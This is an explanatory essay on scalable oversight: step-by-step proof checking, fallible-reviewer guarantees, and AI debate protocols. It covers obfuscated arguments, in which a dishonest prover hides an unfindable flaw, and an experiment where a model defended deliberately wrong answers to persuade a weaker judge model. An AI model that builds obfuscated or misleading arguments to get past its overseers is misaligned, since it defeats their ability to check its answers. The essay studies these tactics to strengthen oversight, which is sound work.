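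A well-known "proof" that 2 = 1 shows how this works. Let a and b both equal 1.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b

The first four lines are true, but the fifth is 2 = 1, which comes from dividing both sides of line 4 by a − b, which is zero. A reader who requires proof that a divisor isn't zero will reject line 5. The same rule works when nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. She checks only whether each line follows from the earlier ones, so she doesn't have to identify the first false line, which would require knowing which lines are true.

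The verifier now needs a fully robust check for steps, one that rejects every invalid step any prover could write. The check must be easier than the task, since a verifier who can judge a step only by solving the problem has gained nothing. She also has to check the argument's own steps, not her substitutes for them. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that if an argument goes from a to b and then from b to c, a proof that c follows from a doesn't establish either step. A verifier who supplies that proof may reach the right verdict on c, but she does so partly by solving the task herself.

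Checking an argument one step at a time can reveal flaws that are hard to see in the whole. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solver has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem to justify it. A language model then judges whether the justification accounts for the *whole* change, so an unstated assumption should show up as an unexplained change.

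They tested this on 95 proofs with one planted error each. The step-by-step judges caught 29 of the 32 hidden premises, while the same model caught 20 when it judged each proof as a whole. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, because these errors are harder to overlook in prose than a missing premise. The step-by-step judges missed three hidden premises even though no prover had searched for premises they would miss.

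Judging lines separately can also miss errors that appear only when the lines are read together. Consider the argument that every law has a lawgiver, gravity is a law, and therefore gravity has a lawgiver. One judge, thinking of statutes, passes the first premise. Another, thinking of physics, passes the second. A third passes the inference because its form is valid. Each judge is right on her own reading, but the conclusion doesn't follow because "law" has changed its meaning. Making the prover define "law" once, and showing every judge the definition, would fix this example. Saldivar and Slivinski warn that a meaning can also drift across many steps with no detectable change at any single step. For formal proofs, a final check of the whole is straightforward. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle. Even when a proof seems complete locally,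 the system rebuilds all of it and has Isabelle check the result.

### When one step contains the whole problem

A prover can write, "The axioms of arithmetic are true, and it is easy to see that the theorem follows." If the theorem follows from the axioms, this single step is valid. But anyone who can judge the step can decide whether the theorem is provable, which was the original task. A less obvious case is an argument with 99 routine steps and one that contains all the difficulty. The referees in the First Proof project found that AI systems often glossed over the hardest steps.

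The verifier can refuse to pass any step she can't judge and ask the prover to break it into smaller ones. This keeps her sound, because refusing more arguments can never make her accept a wrong answer. She doesn't need to know whether the step was invalid or merely too big for her. If a step goes from true lines to a false one and the prover breaks it into smaller steps, at least one of those is also flawed, by the same reasoning about the first false line. Repeating the request should eventually produce a flawed step small enough for her to recognise, unless the argument grows so long that nobody can find the flaw without too much work.

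An honest prover who understands the argument can often break a step into smaller ones without much trouble, but a verifier who fills in the missing steps herself may end up proving the theorem.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested a language-model verifier that fills gaps itself. It tries to write out each step in full, with every theorem the step relies on, and splits any step that is still too coarse. A step it can neither complete nor refute stays open, and a proof with an open step fails. On 21 proofs that AI systems had written for First Proof problems, the verifier accepted none of the 10 flawed ones but rejected three of the 11 valid ones.

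All three refusals concerned conventions that the proofs left unstated. The verifier rejected one proof because specialists assume that a certain kind of group is linear, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two proofs divided by entries on a matrix's diagonal, which practitioners assume are never zero, although the stated conditions allow zeros. The verifier accepted the proof about groups once Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, so a longer version of the proof that stated the convention would probably have passed.

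The same model, told simply to judge one sentence at a time, accepted one flawed proof and rejected two valid ones. Both versions judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, but the stricter one was more sound and less complete. Ten flawed proofs are too few to show that a verifier is sound, because one that wrongly accepts a fifth of such proofs would still reject all ten about 11% of the time. Sun also reports that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified all 21 correctly when asked to find any flaws or gaps, but suspects that it had learned from public discussion of the problems.

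Other strict checkers also reject a good deal of correct work. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates written proofs step by step into the language of the proof assistant Lean. In user studies, the system reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs and marked another four as incomplete. Saldivar and Slivinski's system did not certify 80 of 185 expert-level answers, although 58 of those 80 were correct.

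These refusals don't harm completeness if another argument for the same answer passes. A more serious problem arises when a right answer has no argument in small enough steps. A chess grandmaster may correctly judge that White is winning from the look of the position. To convince a beginner by small steps, she would have to give White's reply to every possible defence. If Black has 30 legal moves each turn, ten turns give about 6 × 10¹⁴ lines of play. A verifier that requires such steps will never accept the grandmaster's answer, even if her judgement is reliable.

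### Doubtful steps and doubtful checks

Splitting an argument into smaller steps also creates more steps, and small doubts about each can add up. The effect depends on whether the steps themselves are uncertain or only the verifier's judgement of them.

Outside mathematics, a step often makes its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each holds with probability 0.99 if the earlier ones do. The chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The conclusion might still be true for another reason, but the argument gives it little support, even though no single step looks doubtful. A verifier who passes every step that is 99% likely to hold will accept this argument, so she isn't sound. For a 95% chance that all 100 steps hold, each would need a probability of about 99.95%. This calculation assumes that the prover hasn't selected the evidence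 to mislead her.

A deductive step is either valid or invalid, so any uncertainty about it is the reader's. Suppose a referee mistakenly passes 1% of invalid steps and mistakenly fails 1% of valid ones, with independent errors. If the premises are true, an argument for a wrong answer has at least one invalid step, so she accepts it with probability at most 1%, however long it is. A correct argument with 100 steps gives her 100 chances to object mistakenly, so she accepts it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The accumulation of her errors over a long argument therefore reduces only completeness, the chance that she accepts a correct argument.

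A solver who makes mistakes at each step is worse off, because those mistakes usually lead to a wrong answer. In an early example from EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, the language model GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic problems one step at a time, and its accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three.

The referee can accept more correct arguments by judging each step three times and going with the majority. If her errors are independent, her error rate falls to about 0.03% per step, and a correct argument with 100 steps passes 97% of the time. But a prover who knows which invalid step she finds convincing can use it, and she will probably find it convincing all three times. To protect her against every prover, the 1% limit on mistaken passes has to hold for the most deceptive step anyone could write.

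### Judges who saw one step each

In 2020, Ought, a research non-profit, published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment on whether people can judge an argument when each sees only a small part of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

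The arguments came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert divided the claim into subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some participants judged whether the quotations supported one subclaim, while others judged whether the main claim would be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

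At depth 0, the judges guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, about as well as tossing a coin. This shows that they didn't know the answers in advance, so any success at greater depth had to come from the arguments.

The arguments helped. The judges accepted 11 claims at each depth, of which nine were true at depth 1 and ten at depth 2. But they rejected 16 of 25 true claims at depth 1 and 14 of 24 at depth 2. These figures also overstate how well the judges did, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as they could while keeping more than 80% of acceptances correct. With another reasonable cut-off at depth 2, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The results don't show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

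This fragility arose mainly because different judges gave very different verdicts on the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average rated most false claims as more likely true than not.

Ought examined the mistakes at depth 2 under the less favourable cut-off. Of nine false claims that passed, eight involved a judge overlooking missing evidence, and eight involved steps that were too complex. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had reached a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The flaw was entirely in the step from the subclaims to the claim, and the second expert couldn't explain this because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

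Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, though no short quotation did. The judges were like someone shown ten selected coin tosses, and checking the step more carefully wouldn't have supplied the missing context.

Twelve true claims failed, half of them because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer might convey over a paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any single sentence. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such claims, but the verifier has to reject each claim until someone writes an argument for it that passes.

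Ought's staff wrote the claims and arguments, and chose claims suited to depth 2, so the results may not apply to other claims. I think the experiment shows that people can sometimes reject an argument for a false claim without knowing the answer, but it gives little reason to think they can do so reliably, even for arguments with about four steps.

### Guarantees for a fallible checker

Zhang and colleagues assume that people make mistakes and ask how many checks a reviewer should make. Their model uses three probabilities for each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she carries out the check correctly. The third, a, is the lowest chance that an honest prover gives her an adequate answer.

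In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the reviewer makes a mistake. Its chance of passing one check is therefore at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Call this p. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and divides it by p each time the claim passes a check. If the claim fails a check, she rejects it. She accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.99, p is 0.505. The score is then about 15 after four passes and 30 after five, so she accepts after the fifth.

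The soundness theorem limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most δ, however the prover adapts its answers to her questions. When the claim is false, the score rises by a factor of 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise falls to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. It is therefore unlikely ever to get large, just as a gambler who starts with £1 and never gets favourable odds has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The reviewer's mistakes needn't be independent, as long as the limits q and c hold whatever has happened so far.

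When an honest prover makes a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product of a × c over all the checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues call a review *certified* if the limits guarantee that both kinds of error are rare enough.

The main example is a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices (square tables of numbers). The direct check is to multiply matrices A and B and compare the result with the claimed product C. The alternative, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, uses a random list t of 0s and 1s. The reviewer multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. If C has a single wrong entry, say in column 7, the two results differ exactly when the seventh number in t is 1, which happens half the time. If C has more errors, the results still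 differ at least half the time. The reviewer can therefore reject a wrong product without computing the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one direct multiplication, giving the reviewer the same total effort for either method. They want at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and at least a 90% chance of accepting a true one.

| | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim | Certified? |
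|---|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Direct multiplication is exact, but in the model the reviewer has only a 93.8% chance of doing it correctly. A Freivalds check can miss up to half of all errors even when she does it correctly, but running five checks compensates for this. With four, she would accept too many false claims, and with six, she would reject too many true ones.

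The comparison depends on an assumption about how mentally demanding each method is. If direct multiplication is only half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, it has at most a 3.4% chance of accepting a false claim and at least a 96.6% chance of accepting a true one. Direct multiplication is then certified too, and it accepts true claims more often than the five checks are guaranteed to. The example therefore proves that several weak checks can be better than one strong check for a fallible reader, but not that they usually are.

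Anyone who applies the theorem has to supply the limits. For matrices, q follows from algebra. The limit c is harder to justify, because it has to hold even if the prover presents accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely. A reviewer's average success rate is no evidence that it does. Nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably carry out the proposed checks.

Zhang and colleagues also had one language model defend deliberately wrong answers to science questions against a smaller model. The smaller model accepted 12 of the 198 answers. It accepted 18 of 198 when the prover was told it was facing a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either rate as an estimate of q, since other strategies might succeed more often.

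Random checks also work well in the matrix example because an error in one entry affects half of all possible checks. Errors in most arguments don't spread like this, and neither does a single clash in a conference schedule. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the reviewer carries out each random check correctly 90% of the time, she would need 332 passes for the same 5% limit. Under the model, a correct schedule has almost no guaranteed chance of surviving that many. Checking each requirement once would be far better. Complexity theorists know how to rewrite a formal proof so that any error shows up in a large share of random checks. For arguments in prose, Zhang and colleagues offer no method of obtaining q from a free-form dialogue.

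## The cost of finding a flaw and the cost of hiding one

A reviewer who checks steps at random will usually miss an error that affects only one of them, but she can do much better if someone tells her where to look. How much this helps depends on how much work it takes to hide a flaw, to find it, and to confirm it once someone has pointed it out.

Finding a flaw and hiding one can take very different amounts of effort. Kempe put no effort into hiding the flaw in his proof, because he didn't know it was there, yet nobody found it for eleven years. Anyone who has Heawood's map can confirm the flaw quickly.

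Premise 3 assumes that the verifier works alone. If someone else finds the flaws and she only has to confirm them, she may have little to do, even on a task she couldn't solve. But someone still has to find the flaws, and a dishonest prover will try to make that take as much work as possible.

### Confirming a flaw that someone points out

In the discussion under John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Paul Christiano compared the post's halting example to a pile of sand. Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. He also thought that fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if nobody expects investigators to catch most of it.

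Christiano agreed that attackers have an advantage, because an attacker can focus on hiding one problem while a defender has to check everywhere. But he argued that the defender can get help. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but a correct claim that it has one is usually easy to verify. He expected people to use AI systems to find problems in the work of other AI systems, so he thought the difficulty of verifying such claims was what mattered. Jan Leike says much the same in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model points out a possible bug, he can judge whether it is a bug much more easily than he could have found it.

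Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a program with a hole that people would struggle to confirm even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that if such programs existed, people would mostly fail to notice them and would find it hard to recognise one even when shown it, so Christiano's failure to come across any was very weak evidence that they are rare. He offered the notorious unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that such programs are not rare. It suggested to him that an ordinary person can't verify the problem in a lawyer's case even when another lawyer points it out.

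Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. People can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, without having to find one that is impossible to recognise. People can also settle disputes about software without following anyone's reasoning, because someone who claims to have found a hole can use it to attack the system. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

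Christiano's reply is convincing for software. A working attack proves that a program is insecure, just as a factor proves that a number isn't prime. But a critic who thinks that one of Singer's moral premises overlooks something has no comparable way to prove it. Juries do have to judge arguments of this kind, but their mistakes don't show that they fail to understand valid objections. Another commenter suggested that courts may not explain the criteria for a verdict clearly, or that jurors may choose to ignore them. A verdict may also be wrong given the facts of the case but reasonable given what the lawyers argued.

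Confirming one flaw also doesn't show that there are no others. A participant in the discussion described a loop in which an AI system points out a problem, people fix it, and the system points out the next one. Eventually people have to accept the work because the system has found nothing more, and how strongly that suggests the work is sound depends on how good the system is at finding flaws.

Suppose half the arguments a reviewer receives are flawed, and a critic that never raises a false alarm reports no flaw in the latest one. If the critic catches 90% of flawed arguments, the chance that this one is flawed is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If the critic catches only 10%, the chance is 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%, barely below the original 50%. So if a prover hides flaws well, the reviewer may learn almost nothing from the critic's silence, even if every flaw would be easy to confirm once found.

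### Setting a critic against the prover

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges which is right. Training both systems to win would reward each for finding flaws in the other's argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, illustrates this with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. He wrote laws that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. If an AI system drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every draft in full to catch phrases like his. But if an equally skilled opponent read the draft and objected to one clause, a judge would only have to understand that clause.

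In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) turned this idea into protocols with mathematical guarantees. The simplest protocol has three steps.

1. The prover writes out every step of its reasoning.
2. The critic picks one step and claims that it is wrong.
3. A person checks that step. The critic wins if it is wrong, and the prover wins if it is right.

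Suppose the question is whether caffeine improves students' learning, and the prover answers it by reviewing 400 studies according to an agreed plan. The plan requires judging whether each study's methods have clear faults. A judge working alone would have to make all 400 judgements, but with a critic she makes only the one the critic disputes. If the prover has misjudged a study in a way that changes the answer, an honest critic can point to it. If the prover has judged every study correctly, a dishonest critic loses whichever study it disputes. The judge reaches the right verdict without knowing whether caffeine helps, so premise 3 is false for her.

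The judge and critic together may need to be able to solve the task. An honest critic needs only slightly more computing than the review itself would take, however much the dishonest prover uses. But a critic that repeats the whole review could have answered the question itself. In this form, debate saves the judge's time by giving the solver's work to the critic. That is very useful if human judgement is scarce and computing is plentiful, but it doesn't make rejecting a wrong answer less work overall than finding the right one.

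The protocol also requires the prover to write out its reasoning in steps that a person can judge. A model may solve a problem quickly with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version that people could follow would be too long to write. A natural remedy is to expand only the disputed part. Suppose the prover's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person would take another 1,000. Writing out everything would take a million steps. If the critic picks one step and the prover expands only that one, they need 2,000.

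The critic now has to know which of the model's steps is wrong before anyone has explained them. This is much harder than recognising a wrong step in a full explanation, and a dishonest prover can choose steps so that the critic can't tell which one is wrong without an explanation.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, and the judges reasoned well but didn't know much physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

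The early rules left dishonest debaters several tricks, such as avoiding precise answers or changing the meaning of an ambiguous word. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for these. To prevent changes of meaning, for example, an opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had read only the earlier part of the debate. If the teammate explained the word differently, the judge could see the inconsistency.

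They found no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that everyone involved in making or attacking it knows to contain a flaw, but nobody can cheaply say where. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. He makes two claims:

1. The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even.
2. If that digit is even, then 2 + 2 = 5.

Together these claims imply the conclusion, but exactly one of them is false, claim 1 if the digit is odd and claim 2 if it is even. Nobody knows the digit, so an honest opponent can only give each claim a 50% chance of being the false one.

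The dishonest debater can support each claim with two more in the same way, using other statements that are about 50% likely to be true. There are then four claims, exactly one of which is still false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

This example would fool nobody, because the digits of π have nothing to do with 2 + 2, but Barnes and Christiano's general recipe uses claims that sound relevant. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough that assuming it would help him defend the wrong answer. He argues for the subclaim, argues that his answer follows from it, and repeats the process for each of these two arguments. Eventually he is either defending something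 true or has gathered enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

In one of the physics problems, the dishonest debater had to defend the answer "It speeds up". He gave two subclaims that together implied this answer, then divided them further. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by examining every claim. As far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for all the physics problems they were studying. But nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so we don't know how often a better-prepared opponent would have succeeded.

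The difficulty is easier to measure in factoring. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding any factors. Suppose a prover claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. He divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The critic can confirm this with a fast test, but to identify the false claim, it would have to find out roughly where the smaller factor lies. If it picks a range at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The prover can then divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and so on. After three rounds, the chance that the critic has picked the right range every time is one in a billion.

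Obfuscated arguments raise a different problem from premise 3, because the critic knows the right answer but still can't find the flaw, and so may be unable to give the judge a reason to reject the argument. The critic can infer that there is a flaw somewhere because the conclusion is false, but a judge who doesn't know that the conclusion is false has only the critic's word that the flaw exists.

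### Why correct arguments can look the same

The judge could protect herself by rejecting any long argument that the critic says has a flaw somewhere. This rule is sound, but it lets a dishonest critic defeat any long argument for a right answer by making that claim.

Random checks don't help the verifier much, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right. Asking for smaller steps only makes the argument longer.

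The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two of them, and each had around 30 claims before it was half complete. An error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The two sides' largest disagreement about any of the simplest claims was over whether its probability was nearly 100% or 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

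Experts often reach their conclusions in far fewer steps than they need to convince a layperson. Like the chess grandmaster, a physicist may be able to convince a layperson only by replacing her judgement with a long chain of small steps. She may be unable to find an error in that chain quickly, even though she is right about the answer. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write such a chain.

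Obfuscated arguments are therefore a realistic example of premise 1. In both cases, a judge who can make only a few checks sees a long argument, a prover who says it is reliable, and a critic who says it isn't. In a later discussion, Barnes wrote that she had always thought of this as a completeness problem, since a judge can stay sound by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated.

The judge could do better if she knew whether the debaters would find any flaw that existed. This is possible in the example about primes, where the honest side can offer a proof that the fast test works. Mathematicians understand such proofs well enough to find errors in them, so if the critic can't point to an error, there probably isn't one. But finding factors is so hard that the critic's failure to find one in any of the 1,000 ranges is almost no evidence that there isn't one. For the physics problems, the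 honest debaters had no equally clear way to convince a judge that they would have found an error.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the critic test whether the prover can solve its own subproblems. In the prime example, the critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the prover which range contains a factor of the product. Because the critic knows the factors, it can show the judge that the prover can't answer, which leaves the judge little reason to trust the prover's claims about the original number.

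This works only if the critic can prepare problems whose answers it knows and the prover can't tell them apart from the real ones. Nobody can do this for some problems, such as finding an input for which a function that scrambles its input unpredictably outputs all zeros. The only known way to prepare an example with a known solution is to solve the problem. The critic could easily choose an input first and use its output as the target, but the prover would see that the target was different.

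### A critic that only has to state its doubts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call the prover Alice and the critic Bob. Bob only has to estimate probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice claims an answer, and Bob states how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, with a fixed rule for what follows from them.
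3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, and so on, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

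Suppose Alice again claims that a number is prime, but divides the possible factors into only ten ranges. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, but not which. He says so and gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice now has to bet that one of them is wrong. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the range has no factor, and loses 0.9 once in ten, when it has one. Her average gain is

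0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average. She can profit only if she knows something about where the factor is, so Bob can defeat the argument without finding the flaw.

A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against a correct argument. If Alice gives ten true subclaims and her conclusion needs all of them, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He then completely denies a true conclusion, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. Alice can pick one and prove him wrong, but only by that amount, and he can make his errors smaller over several rounds.

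Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable at a step if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. For the conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure. When ρ is low, Bob can't cast serious doubt on the conclusion without making a large error about some subclaim, which Alice can then expose.

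If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, honesty guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims, however much computing power Bob uses. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly. Only Alice's guarantee requires stability, so the protocol may reject an unstable argument that is correct, but an honest Bob can still beat an unstable argument that is wrong.

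These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they don't protect the judge on each one. Bob's "comparable" computing can exceed Alice's by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by adjusting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for a hard task, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem, which came from a faulty definition of stability.

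In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Her objection seems right for the honest physics arguments as the debaters wrote them, since an error in any one of their many claims could have defeated them. The protocol keeps the judge from accepting obfuscated arguments, but the judge could already avoid that by rejecting every argument of that shape. The judge still needed a way to accept the correct ones, and the protocol accepts only those that are stable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out the research agenda of a team at the UK AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as something debate still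 needs.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but simplifies Bob's job. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the current subclaim.

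Suppose we would believe a claim if a majority of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the papers she counted in favour. His chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

He only needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on the papers, not which papers are bad or whether the claim is true.

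If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn her majority. Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, he objects that the argument is too sensitive rather than searching for the bad paper.

Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the same ρ as in the stability condition. It can be described using a game. A liar secretly chooses which of Alice's answers are wrong, with enough wrong answers to make her conclusion false, and a checker examines one answer. The liar tries to avoid being caught. If both play as well as possible, choosing at random where that helps, the checker catches the liar with probability 1/ρ. If ρ is 4, Bob can catch a lie with a probability of at least 1/4. The calculation that produces ρ also gives how often he should pick each subclaim.

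The table applies this to 99 papers. The last column shows how many different papers Bob would have to check to have at least a 95% chance of finding one that Alice is wrong about.

| Alice's argument | Fewest papers she is wrong about if the claim is false | ρ | Papers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper is enough, and this one supports the claim | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The claim needs a majority, and 66 support it | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 10 |
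| The claim needs a majority, and 50 support it | 1 of 50 | 50 | 48 |
| The claim needs all 99, and all support it | 1 of 99 | 99 | 95 |

This also clarifies the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth. One hole is enough to make a program insecure, so ρ is 1 for the claim that a program has a security hole, and the judge can check it by looking where the critic points. The claim that a program has no holes is true only if every part is safe, so ρ is as large as the number of parts. Christiano was right that claims of the first kind are usually easy to check, but a customer who wants secure software needs the program's author to establish that it has no holes.

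In a debate with several rounds, Alice may have to lie about a subclaim, then about a part of that subclaim, and so on. In each round Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking something false, so his chance of catching her after d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims per step, three rounds and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64. If they repeat the debate 191 times, he has at least a 95% chance of catching her. Checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements. But if every conclusion needed all 99 of its subclaims, ρ would be 99 and random checks would save almost nothing.

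Unlike the guarantee for prover–estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and Bob's strategy works against every Alice. But it assumes that the judge of the final subclaim never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, independently each time, an honest Alice would win all 191 debates only about 15% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but would then need more debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

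The protocol also assumes that Alice's rule for combining the subclaims is right. If most of the papers on a subject are sound by ordinary standards but share an undetected bias, Alice can truthfully report what they found and still reach a false conclusion. Random checks protect the judge from lies about the papers but not from misleading arguments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgements are its only source of information about the subclaims. Suppose every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the lowest level are all different. To be right with probability 1 − ε, a checker then needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ judgements. For ρᵈ = 64 and an error rate of 5%, that is at least 58. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole argument.

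The reason is easiest to see for an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right. If a checker examines only 100 of them, at least one step has a 10% or lower chance of being examined. A liar can put the only flaw there, and the checker will miss it at least 90% of the time. Li and colleagues' proof extends this to arguments where the liar needs several wrong answers at once.

### What a critic can refute without solving the task

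A critic who can't solve the task can, with little effort, refute a wrong argument that is short enough to check in full. The same is true of a long argument if its conclusion would survive a few errors and it doesn't need many rounds of debate. If the conclusion of such an argument is false, many of its subclaims must be false too, so the critic will soon find a false one by picking at random. Premise 3 fails for both kinds of argument, since neither the critic nor the judge needs to know the answer.

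Long arguments that depend on every step are harder to refute, but some critics can do it. Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof by understanding the method well enough to build a map on which it failed. The lower bound doesn't apply to him, because it assumes that the critic knows nothing about a step except what the judge says when asked. Barnes makes a similar point about the proof that the fast test for primes works. That proof may be as fragile as the argument about 1,000 ranges, but mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed step is right. We need experiments to find out how often language models have this kind of insight.

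The remaining arguments are long and fragile, and no available insight helps find their flaws. A verifier can be sound by rejecting all of them, but it is then complete only if every right answer has another argument that is short, robust or easy for a critic to search for flaws. Many scientific claims have several independent lines of evidence, and Barnes thinks the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better if they had used more of them. A mathematical proof usually fails if one step fails, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could prove mathematical subclaims formally in Lean and save debate for the others.

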